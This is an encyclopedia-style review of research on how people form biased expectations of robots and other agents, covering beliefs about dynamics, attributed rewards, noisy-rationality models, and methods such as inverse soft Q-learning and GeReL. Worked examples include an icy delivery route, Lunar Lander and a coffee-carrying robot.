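# Biased human expectations of robots and other agents: beliefs about dynamics, rewards and computation

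## How a person comes to expect something of an agent

An agent, in artificial intelligence and robotics, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, the software that drives a car, or another person. People who live or work near an agent predict what it will do, often without noticing, and act accordingly. These predictions are their expectations of the agent, and an expectation is biased when it consistently errs in the same direction. Research on biased expectations comes mainly from human-robot interaction and reward learning. In human-robot interaction, expectations matter because a robot that moves in ways its coworkers did not foresee can lose their trust. In reward learning, a program uses people's actions or judgements to estimate what they want, so a person who judges an agent against a mistaken expectation supplies mistaken data.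 The best-known kind of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a system on people's comparisons between its outputs.

People's actions can partly reveal what they expect of an agent. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019), 102 online participants steered an avatar across a grid while trying not to collide with a virtual robot. Depending on the condition, the robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the participant. The experimenters explained the robot's strategy before each set of trials and checked that participants had understood. From the participants' moves alone, a program could recover some noisy information about which strategy they believed the robot was following. Because the explanations were true, the study bears on whether expectations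 shape action, but it doesn't show how accurate people's expectations are when nobody briefs them.

### The parts of the model

Formal work in this area mostly describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A state describes how things are at a given moment, such as where a robot is and whether it can still move. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function scores states or actions, which defines what counts as doing well. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Most versions add a discount factor, which makes later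 reward count for less, but the example that follows does not use one.

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town in winter. It can take a short icy route, which subtracts 1 from its reward, or a long dry route, which subtracts 3, whether or not it arrives. Arriving adds 10 and getting stuck adds nothing. The person watching the robot has the same reward function. The true chance of getting stuck is 0.1 on the icy route and 0 on the dry route. The expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 for the icy route and 10 − 3 = 7 for the dry route, so the optimal policy is to take the icy route.

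The person has watched cars slide on that road all week, and she puts the robot's chance of getting stuck at 0.5. She therefore values the icy route at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and the dry route still at 7, so she expects the robot to take the longer, dry route. Her arithmetic is correct and she has the robot's goal right. Only her believed dynamics are wrong. The size of the error matters because the two routes are worth the same at a believed chance of 0.2. Someone who guessed 0.15 would also be wrong about the ice but would still correctly expect the robot to take the icy route.

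### Expectation as the output of a computation

The example already contains the model on which most of this literature rests. The person takes a reward function and a set of believed dynamics, does something with them, and arrives at a policy:

expectation = C(reward function, believed dynamics)

Here C stands for her way of computing. In *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, a doctoral dissertation on people who hold wrong beliefs about robots, Gong (2022) uses a function of this form to explain ratings. The person works out the policy she would expect, then scores the robot's behaviour by comparing it with that policy. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) let the computation return a set of policies, since a person may think that several courses of action are equally likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational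 agents* (2017) uses a similar function, a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. Their planner produces the person's own behaviour, whereas C produces the behaviour she predicts of another agent.

Gong usually puts the person's own reward function into C, and at one point describes the expectation as the policy the person thinks the agent should follow. That is closer to what she wants the agent to do than to what she predicts it will do. The two are the same if she assumes the agent is pursuing exactly what she wants, as in the icy-route example, but they differ if she thinks the manufacturer built it to save battery even when that goes against what she wants.

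Gong divides the biases into those that come from rewards, from beliefs about dynamics, and from the computations in decision-making. When a person predicts an agent's behaviour, a reward bias means she credits the agent with a reward function other than the one it acts on. (Her own wishes can differ from the agent's reward function without being an error.) A dynamics bias means her beliefs about the dynamics differ systematically from the true dynamics, as with the ice. A computational bias means she has both inputs right but systematically derives the wrong behaviour from them, for instance because she gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. The division follows from the model's form, a computation with two inputs, and is not an experimental finding. Gong studies only the dynamics, and assumes that people compute well apart from noise. The division may not let us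 locate an error from behaviour alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that either a term in the reward function or a bias in the planning could account for any particular behaviour.

Noise differs from all of these. It makes errors vary, while bias sets their average, a distinction Gong takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Suppose the robot's true chance of getting stuck is 0.1. If a hundred people's guesses scatter evenly around that value, their average will be close to the truth. But if the guesses cluster around 0.5, asking another hundred people only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), found something like such a cluster when they asked people how a car would brake on a sleety day. Of 14 valid participants, 12 expected it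 to slow down effectively, but in the simulation it did not. The group was small, and the experimenters had just shown them the car braking under regular conditions, but errors that lean so heavily one way are hard to explain as noise.

### Whose computational limits?

These papers use the phrase "computational limits" for two different things. One is the person's own difficulty in working out what the agent will do. She may be unable to compare two routes with forty junctions each, whatever she thinks of the robot. This limit is a property of C. The other is the ability she attributes to the agent. She may see at once that the icy route is better and still expect the robot to take the long one, because she thinks it has a crude route planner that sticks to main roads. Her belief about the planner goes into C alongside her beliefs about the reward function and the dynamics, and her own reasoning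 may be perfect.

Authors differ in whether they mean the observer's own cognitive limits or the ability she attributes to the agent. Gong and Zhang include noise in the expectation to account for the observer's limits. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention that people may often attribute lower cognitive capability to a robot, but they don't pursue the point. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, focus on attributed ability. In their main example, a car can take a quick road along the edge of a cliff or a slow road well away from it. The quick road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a person who doubts the car's driving has good reason to prefer the slow one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, state explicitly that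 the probability an observer assigns to a behaviour in their model reflects both what she expects of the agent's computation and her own cognitive limitations.

Beliefs about a robot's ability are also closely related to beliefs about its dynamics, and the two can support the same prediction. A person who expects the wheels to slip on ice has a belief about dynamics, while one who expects the robot to choose badly among its available actions, or to carry out its choice clumsily, has a belief about ability. The word "capability" blurs this distinction because Gong uses it for what a robot's actions can physically bring about.

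### The noisy-rationality formula

So far the person has expected one route outright. People are rarely so definite, and two people with the same beliefs will not always answer alike. The usual way to represent this is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after the physicist whose distribution it borrows:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities one computes exp(β × value) for every option and divides each result by their sum. An option can be a single action, a route or a whole course of events. With only two options the formula reduces to

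P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

so that nothing matters except the difference in value and the number β. In the example, the person who believes in a 0.5 chance of getting stuck sees a difference of 3 in favour of the dry route. At β = 1 she expects that route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95.

The parameter β, known as the rationality parameter or rationality coefficient, sets how strongly an option's value affects the person's expectation. At β = 0, every option is equally probable. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. The person expects the long dry route with the following probabilities under the two beliefs about the ice.

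| β | Believes 0.1 (true) | Believes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| very large | near 0 | near 1 |

A higher β moves the person towards the correct expectation when she holds the true belief, but makes her more confident in a wrong expectation when she holds the false one. "Rationality" here means only how closely she follows the values she has computed, whatever beliefs went into them. How far a low β can stand in for a systematic error is a separate question.

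The number β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. If all costs and prizes in the example doubled, β = 0.5 would give the same probabilities that β = 1 gives now. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the model assumes a coefficient of 1, and that estimating the coefficient requires a reward function known in advance for calibration. Even a well-estimated β would not show whether the limits it measures are the agent's or the observer's. Sreedharan and colleagues describe β as the level of determinism the observer perceives in the agent's choice of plans, but they also suggest a low β for an observer who cannot distinguish between strategies of similar cost. The remaining 5 per cent in the icy-route example could mean that the person thinks the robot makes a mistake one time in twenty, or that she is a little unsure of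 the calculation.

The same formula has several uses. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses it to model a person's own actions, with a value for each action in each state, and models systematic biases such as pessimism and loss aversion as separate changes to the person's planning. Sreedharan and colleagues use it to model what an observer expects of an agent, with the negative of the cost of a whole behaviour in the exponent. In RLHF it gives the probability that a person prefers one output to another, based on the difference in reward instead of the difference in value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making, and says that standard approaches treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

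The formula's appeal is partly mathematical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists two derivations. In one, the formula is the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond certain constraints implied by the observed behaviour. In the other, it describes a decision-maker who must spend energy to find out which option is best. Neither derivation shows that the formula is the true account of human choice. Random-utility models, which market researchers use widely, are a plausible alternative. In these models, people pick the best option after random variation is added to their valuations.

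### Why a wrong expectation does harm

A biased expectation leads a person to misjudge good behaviour. The delivery robot crosses the ice because that route is worth more, but the person thinks it had only even odds of keeping the parcel safe, and so gives it a low rating or stops it halfway. Gong gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot grip hardwood and may get stuck in any room that has it. When it sensibly cleans everything except the hardwood living room, an owner who does not know about this problem gives it a low rating. A biased expectation can also lead a person to rate bad behaviour too highly. The same cleaner may get stuck in the living room and slowly clean it, and an owner who believes that it cleans one room at a time may give it a high rating.

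The harm extends to other situations when a machine learns from such judgements. Gong describes a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who fears that rain will damage the robot prefers it to keep to covered paths in wet weather. She wants her package and an undamaged robot, but the robot may learn that covered paths are rewarding in themselves and take them in sunshine too.

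Feedback can also mislead when people are wrong about what the agent has just done, rather than about what its actions lead to. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to the behaviour the person believed she saw, which requires a model of her beliefs.

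Suppose a robot learns that a person chooses the dry route over the icy one with probability 0.95, takes β to be 1, and assumes that she knows the true chance of getting stuck. To fit her choices, it must value the dry route 3 above the icy one, although the dry route is worth 1 less under the true dynamics. It could do this by inferring that she attaches an extra penalty of 4 to driving on ice. If she then fits spiked tyres and the chance of getting stuck falls to zero, the icy route is worth 9 to her and the dry route 7. With the extra penalty, the robot still scores the icy route at 5, so it takes the longer, dry route.

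## Wrong beliefs about what an agent's actions do

The delivery robot avoids ice even on spiked tyres because its program assumed that the owner knew the true chance of getting stuck. A better program would also estimate what she believes about the ice. A few researchers have built such programs and tested them, but on very few people.

T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and T_H(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to that outcome. Her beliefs about the dynamics are biased if T_H differs systematically from T, for example if she overestimates the danger on every icy road.

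A person may also predict wrongly because she doesn't know what state the robot is in. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a person and a robot who sort cubes into two boxes. While the person fetches a cube from another table, the robot may put one of the remaining cubes into either box. When she returns, she can see which box it chose if the boxes are transparent, but not if they are opaque. Shekhar and colleagues assume that people have the robot's action model right, so even with opaque boxes she knows what happens when the robot places a cube. She just doesn't know which box it used, and the robot can fix this by telling her, by answering her question, or by waiting to place another cube until she is watching.

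Seeing where a robot is doesn't correct a wrong belief about its dynamics. The owner who sees her robot turn onto the icy road knows exactly where it is but still expects it to get stuck, and she will expect the same on the next icy road. However, the line between ignorance of the state and a wrong belief about dynamics depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. An owner who hasn't heard about the spiked tyres is ignorant of the state if the model includes tyre type in it, but has a wrong belief about what driving on ice does if the model leaves tyres out. Gong takes the second approach with the waterproof delivery robot, treating the owner's fear of rain as a wrong belief about dynamics.

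### Recovering beliefs from actions

People use wrong beliefs about dynamics to choose actions as well as to make predictions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) propose that a person whose actions look poor may be planning almost perfectly given her beliefs about how the world works. They cite a classic psychological study in which people's judgements about projectiles fitted an Aristotelian theory of motion better than Newton's, and people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who believes that a spacecraft stops when its engine does will overshoot the target, turn round and overshoot it again, even if she chooses each action carefully.

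If we know what such a person wants, we can infer her beliefs from her actions. Suppose the owner drives the delivery robot by remote control. Arriving is worth 10 to her, and taking the icy or dry route subtracts 1 or 3 from that. She takes the dry route about 95 per cent of the time. At β = 1, that frequency means the dry route is worth about 3 more to her than the icy one. The dry route is worth 7, so the icy one must be worth about 4. Since 10 × (1 − p) − 1 = 4 when p = 0.5, she must believe the chance p of getting stuck on the icy route is about 0.5.

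In longer tasks the value of an action depends on everything that may come after it. Reddy and colleagues write Q(s, a) for the value the person attaches to action a in state s, and assume that three equations hold:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T_H

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions a

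The first equation is the noisy-rationality formula, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The second sets an action's value to its immediate reward R plus the average value of the next state, multiplied by the discount factor γ. Her beliefs enter here, because the average is over the states she thinks will follow. The third gives each state a value close to its best action's value.

Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses a record of a person's actions on several tasks whose reward functions are known. It starts with one estimate of the person's believed dynamics for all tasks and a separate estimate of Q for each task. It then adjusts these estimates to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the second equation differ. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics don't work here because they learn from the outcome of each action,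 and the record contains only the real outcomes, not the ones the person expected.

Many different beliefs can fit the same actions. With a single task, anything the person does fits the belief that it would take her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use many targets, since a person can't sensibly believe that one button leads to all of them. They also try assuming that the person only expects outcomes that some available action could really produce, as if she had pressed one button while meaning another. They say the method could in principle work without known reward functions, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find in practice.

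The first tests used simulated people. One simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares with the direction buttons scrambled, and the program's estimate of the scrambling improved as the number of targets grew. The limit on believed outcomes helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it changed from square to square. Another simulated user steered as though inertia did not exist, and the program recovered that belief correctly. The estimates also helped with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's actions. A standard method failed to learn the simulated user's rewards when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but learned them accurately when given the estimated beliefs.

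### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks. After reading the rules and practising for 9 to 18 rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. For each command, the assistance program worked out where the lander would have gone next under the dynamics the player believed in, then issued the command that would come closest to that result under the game's real physics.

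Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, set the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these parameters and found the mixture of settings that best explained how people played. Game speed mattered much more than the other six parameters, and people played as if the game were slower than it was. Unassisted players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

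The players also seem to have erred in the same direction, which fits bias better than noise. Each player's assistance came from a model trained on earlier participants' unassisted rounds. When Reddy and colleagues trained a model on the player's own rounds, they got the same model.

It is less clear that the players *believed* the game was slow. A player who knows the true speed but reacts a moment late will also press buttons that would have suited a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them, and so use a simplified model. The error would then be in their computation, not their beliefs. The improvement in landings doesn't show which explanation is right. The assisted lander flew 30 per cent slower on average, which might help anyone land it, and the study did not compare this assistance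 with any other kind. The study does show that assuming the wrong physics explains people's play better than assuming the real physics, and well enough to build useful assistance on.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

In a game, the rules fix what counts as success, but a household robot doesn't know its owner's reward function, so it has to estimate her rewards and her beliefs from the same data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman, Gindele and colleagues had already estimated rewards and dynamics together, but their aim was to learn from demonstrations when the true dynamics were unknown and there was too little data to learn them separately. A demonstrator's choices depend on both the dynamics and the reward function, so they contain information about both. In a synthetic decision problem and a transfer task,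 joint estimation used data more efficiently and gave more accurate results.

SERD, the method of Herman and colleagues, was not designed for demonstrators with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. As Reddy and colleagues point out, its equations contain terms for the demonstrator's beliefs, but the algorithm and the experiments set those beliefs equal to the real dynamics. They adapted SERD to let the beliefs vary and tested it on their simulated user with scrambled buttons. The adapted version did better than random guessing but much worse than their own method, which had the advantage of learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

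Jointly estimating an expert's rewards and beliefs about dynamics is hard because either can explain the same action. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a program fitting an expert's behavior can make an action look sensible either by raising its reward or by changing the believed dynamics so that the action leads somewhere better. Unless something constrains both, the program can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about the dynamics.

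Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to estimate a person's reward function and her beliefs about the robot's dynamics together, using a method called GeReL (generalized reward learning). The robot performs a set of random demonstrations, the person rates each one, and a program estimates both from the ratings. The program is given the robot's true dynamics and a list of features that might matter to her, such as distance from a goal. The unknowns are therefore a set of weights w on those features and, for every pair of state and action, her believed probability distribution over next states. Gong and Zhang call the whole set of distributions Θ.

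As in Gong's dissertation, they assume that a rating reflects how well the demonstration agrees with the policy the person expects. For a demonstration with actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ,

predicted rating = γ_max × [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here γ_max is the highest rating on the scale, and π is the policy she expects, softened so that better actions are more probable but no action is ruled out. The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/n, is a geometric mean, so long demonstrations don't score lower merely for being long. On a scale up to 10, three steps with expected probabilities of 0.9 each earn a rating of 9. If one of the three is surprising, with a probability of only 0.1, the rating falls to 4.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 6.3.

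Real raters may not score robots the way this formula does. The formula depends on the robot's choices and not directly on their outcomes, so a robot that takes the expected action but spills the coffee through bad luck loses no points for the spill itself. The formula also lowers the score wherever several actions are equally good. If going up and going right are equally good, each can have a probability of at most 0.5, so a flawless robot gets at most half the maximum score for that step.

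For any guess at w and Θ, the program can compute π and so predict every rating. It treats the actual ratings as scattered around the predictions in a bell curve. Ideally it would then calculate how probable every combination of w and Θ is, given the ratings, but the exact calculation is too complex. Gong and Zhang approximate the answer with a simpler distribution q. It consists of a bell curve over the weights and, for each of the distributions in Θ, a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The program adjusts q to maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

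L(q) = E_q[log p(ratings, demonstrations, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

E_q means the average over guesses drawn from q. The first term is high for guesses that fit both the ratings and the prior assumptions, and the second keeps q from concentrating too much on one guess. The program draws a batch of guesses from q, works out the expected policy and predicted ratings for each, and shifts q towards the guesses that did better. It repeats these steps until q barely changes.

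Gong and Zhang treat the weights and the beliefs as independent in q to make the calculation manageable. But an owner's ratings may make it clear that she either dislikes ice or overrates its danger, without making it clear which. q can't represent this link between the weights and the beliefs, so GeReL may overstate the support for one explanation. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that reward learning has no unique solution and that learning the believed dynamics as well makes the problem worse. They choose among the solutions by making assumptions about the form of the answer, and they argue that a well-known impossibility result applies only when the person's way of computing is also unknown.

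### The simulation

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on simulated ratings. The robot moved around a grid of 49 squares with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of −5 in another. In one version, the simulated person thought that the "up" action would move the robot down and the "down" action would move it up. In another, she had all four directions mixed up. Gong and Zhang compared GeReL with three alternatives. The first was their own adaptation of SERD, which also estimates rewards and beliefs together. The second, GeReL−, is GeReL with the beliefs fixed at the true dynamics. The third was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt-IRL), a standard method from 2008 that also assumes correct beliefs. It learned from demonstrations of the simulated person's policy instead of ratings.

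In the table, lower numbers are better. Reward error and belief error are distances between the estimate and the truth. Policy error measures how far the estimated expectation is from the simulated person's actual expectation.

| Simulated person's false belief | Error | GeReL | SERD (adapted) | GeReL− | MaxEnt-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down reversed | Reward | 12.17 | 16.43 | 26.72 | 23.32 |
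| Up and down reversed | Belief | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Up and down reversed | Policy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| All four directions mixed up | Reward | 12.61 | 17.62 | 23.96 | 28.02 |
| All four directions mixed up | Belief | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All four directions mixed up | Policy | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 1.55 |

When the simulated person believed that up and down were reversed, the two methods that assume correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of what she wanted. If the reward is at the top of the grid, she expects the robot to choose "down", because she thinks that will take it up, and she gives low ratings to a robot that chooses "up". A program that assumes she understands the controls infers that she wants the robot at the bottom.

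GeReL's reward error of 12.17 is well above zero, but its estimates had the right pattern of high and low rewards. The test also suited GeReL, because Gong and Zhang generated the simulated ratings with the bell-curve noise it assumes, and a person who reverses two buttons everywhere has an unusually simple false belief. The results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold.

Gong later extended the approach to comparisons, in which a person sees two clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the one she prefers. The newer method, PrefBias, gives each clip a weight. Leaving aside the starting state, the weight is

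(product of T_H(s′ | s, a) over the steps) × exp(sum of the rewards)

and the probability that she prefers a clip is its weight divided by the total for both clips. Her beliefs play a different role here from their role in GeReL. In GeReL they shape the policy she expects, while in PrefBias they determine how likely each clip looks to her. If she thinks ice is treacherous, a clip of the robot crossing it without a slip counts as improbable and loses weight, though a real owner might be pleasantly surprised.

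Gong tested PrefBias only on simulated people. In one task, an agent could reach its goal through an icy corridor, which it handled well, or a sandy one, where it might get stuck. The simulated person expected the agent to move unpredictably on ice and to cope with sand. An existing method, which ignores people's beliefs, learned to take the sandy corridor. PrefBias learned to take the icy one, and with 800 comparisons it did as well as an agent trained directly on the true rewards. It also beat the existing method on two simulated walking robots, though with widely varying results on one of them. In a version of Lunar Lander with a hidden wind, neither method matched the agent trained on the true rewards. PrefBias estimated beliefs more accurately when Gong started it from the true dynamics instead of random values. Starting there makes sense if people's beliefs are a distorted version of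 the truth, as Gong assumes, but may work poorly otherwise.

### The coffee-robot study

Gong and Zhang also tried GeReL on real people. In their scenario, a robot buys coffee and carries it to someone's office. In the rain, it can either get wet or hold an umbrella, which may make it spill the coffee. They recruited 20 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to see a humanoid robot and another 20 to see a wheeled robot perform the same demonstrations. They removed those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which left 12 for each robot.

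Before the demonstrations, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella. The average was 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047). On the same scale, they rated how much they cared about the robot getting wet, and the averages were 3.67 and 2.83 (p = 0.027). In the scenario's true dynamics, the humanoid was less likely to spill than the mobile robot.

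Participants then rated the demonstrations. From these ratings, GeReL estimated that those who saw the humanoid thought spills more likely and cared more about wetness, which agrees with their answers. GeReL−, which assumed that participants knew the true spill risk, wrongly estimated that they cared less. This may be because underestimating the spill risk a person has in mind leads a program to underestimate her concern about wetness. Suppose she thinks the umbrella brings a 0.6 chance of a spill, assigns a spill a penalty of 10, and still wants the robot to use the umbrella. The penalty she assigns to a wet robot must then be more than 6. A program that assumes a 0.2 chance of a spill can explain the same choice with any penalty above 2.

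Two groups of 12 are very small, and Gong and Zhang had excluded 40 per cent of the people they recruited. They also ran two tests, and a standard correction for that would lower the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.025, which neither result would meet. The averages are a reason to look for the effect in a larger sample, but we can't infer its size from them.

The finding that participants were wrong also depends on the true spill risks, which Gong and Zhang chose. Participants had only the instructions and a picture to judge from. If the experimenters had made the humanoid clumsier, the same answers would have been correct in direction. The study is therefore evidence that a robot's appearance can change what people believe about its actions, but not that people usually misjudge humanoids.

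The "true" preference against which Gong and Zhang checked GeReL has a similar problem. It is a participant's own answer on a five-point scale, and people can be mistaken or vague about how much they care. The answer may also reflect a belief about dynamics. Someone may worry about a humanoid getting wet because she thinks rain will damage it, as the owner of the waterproof delivery robot did. If so, part of the difference in "preference" is another difference in belief, and the question can't separate the two.

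### Where the beliefs come from

Earlier work in human-robot interaction led Gong and Zhang to expect appearance to matter. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *FFAB*, introduced the term "form-function attribution bias" for the way people judge what a robot can do from how it looks. *Elements of Robot Morphology* (2026), a study of how designers choose a robot's shape, summarises the earlier finding as a tendency to overestimate a robot's capabilities on the basis of its form. The coffee study doesn't fit that summary neatly. Participants expected the humanoid to spill more, even though a robot with arms and hands might seem better suited to carrying a cup and an umbrella. They may have guessed that it would be unsteady on its feet, but Gong and Zhang did not ask about this.

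In three much larger online studies, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (*MUFaSAA Dataset*) measured what people expect of 165 existing robots. The first study had 382 participants. They note that people are more likely to use a robot as intended when their expectations match what it can do. Such data can show that people expect more of one design than another, but to find out whether they expect too much, researchers would also need to measure what each robot can do.

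Recent research has concentrated on whether people think a robot has a mind. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reviews evidence that people tend to attribute more mental capacities to more human-like robots, though the relationship may not be linear. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports a study in which people were far more likely to see a realistic humanoid as capable of independent action and emotional experience if it had eyes. These findings bear only indirectly on beliefs about dynamics, because a person can think a robot has intentions and feelings without knowing whether its wheels grip on ice.

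*Beyond embodiment*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people rated a robot as more intelligent and competent when it moved efficiently than when it moved inefficiently. The robots were NAO, a small humanoid; Duckiebot, a little wheeled vehicle; and Sphero BOLT, a rolling ball. There was strong evidence that the effect did not depend on the robot's form. Form may still influence what people think before the robot moves, which is when Gong and Zhang asked their two questions.

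If people revise their beliefs as they watch, some of these biases may fade with experience. Gong and Zhang showed only seven demonstrations (eight, according to Gong's dissertation) to limit how much participants could learn. The Lunar Lander players practiced much more, but it helped them less than one might expect. After 45 unassisted rounds, they rated their agreement that they had improved over time at an average of 3.08 out of 7, slightly on the side of disagreement.

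## Differing rewards and wrongly specified rewards

A person who knows exactly what an agent's actions do can still mispredict its behaviour if she is wrong about its reward. Four reward functions are easy to confuse. The wanted reward describes what she would like to happen. The attributed reward is the one she thinks the agent is pursuing. The written reward is the one she or an engineer specifies, and the optimised reward is the one the agent's program actually maximises. Of these, she uses only the attributed reward to predict the agent's behaviour, so she has a reward bias only if it differs from the optimised reward. People often base the attributed reward on the wanted and written rewards.

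Sometimes a person misjudges an agent's rewards just because she hasn't seen enough of the agent. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that values safety far above speed and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who thinks the car weighs safety and speed differently won't expect the braking, and it may frighten her.

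A person who assumes that an agent optimises the reward she wants will mispredict its behaviour when it optimises a different one. Suppose the makers of a delivery robot reward it only for speed, but its owner also cares about her flower beds. She expects the robot to go round the beds, but it drives across them.

The written reward can also leave out part of what the person wants. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to pass certain landmarks on the way. Even if she wants to see them, she has no reason to say so, because she thinks every route goes past them. The agent then plans a journey by metro, which runs underground, so she doesn't see the landmarks.

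Finally, the reward an agent optimises can differ from the one its designer thought she had written. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an engineer, Alice, rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off grass. The reward depends on a program that recognises terrain. When the robot meets lava, which the program wasn't trained on, the classification is meaningless, and so is the reward. Alice expects the robot to take a sensible route to the target, but it may drive into the lava.

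### Inferring a reward from behaviour

When nobody tells people what a robot is after, they can try to work it out from what it does. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, models this as Bayesian inference. The person considers several candidate reward functions, each written θ, and assumes that the robot is approximately rational:

P(behaviour | θ) ∝ exp(total reward of the behaviour under θ)

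new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(behaviour | θ)

The first line is the noisy-rationality formula, which the person now applies to the robot.

Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive. In traffic, an aggressive car gets 2 more reward from cutting in front of another car than from merging behind it, and a defensive car gets 2 less. By the formula, an aggressive car cuts in with probability 0.88 and a defensive one with probability 0.12. If the passenger sees the car cut in once, her belief that it is aggressive should rise from 0.5 to 0.88. If she only sees it change lanes on an empty road, where both kinds of car drive alike, her belief should stay at 0.5.

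A robot that models the observer this way can choose the behaviour that most increases her belief in its actual reward function. In one study that Dragan summarises, a robot arm reached for one of two bottles and exaggerated its movement to the right to show that it was going for the right-hand one. This path was less efficient, but participants identified the goal faster. A car can likewise demonstrate its driving style in a situation where the style makes a difference, such as merging in traffic.

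Huang and colleagues tested this kind of teaching with a simulated car that was not especially cautious about other vehicles. Participants watched examples of its driving, then tried to pick its path from four options in each of six new situations. One version of the teaching program assumed that people make perfect inferences, so it showed them a single example, which in theory was enough to rule out every wrong reward function. The most successful of the other versions assumed that people can't tell similar-looking paths apart. Its examples led to significantly better predictions than the single example did (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than examples from randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

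The participants' errors suggest why. People who had seen the car use only one strategy in a type of situation, such as merging in front, tended to think it always would. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no examples of merging. Huang and colleagues then chose examples that covered both strategies, and these did beat the random examples (p = 0.049), though they note that the result isn't corrected for multiple comparisons. They also suggest that people may partly learn a robot's behavior directly, without inferring its reward function. If so, the Bayesian model leaves out one way expectations become biased.

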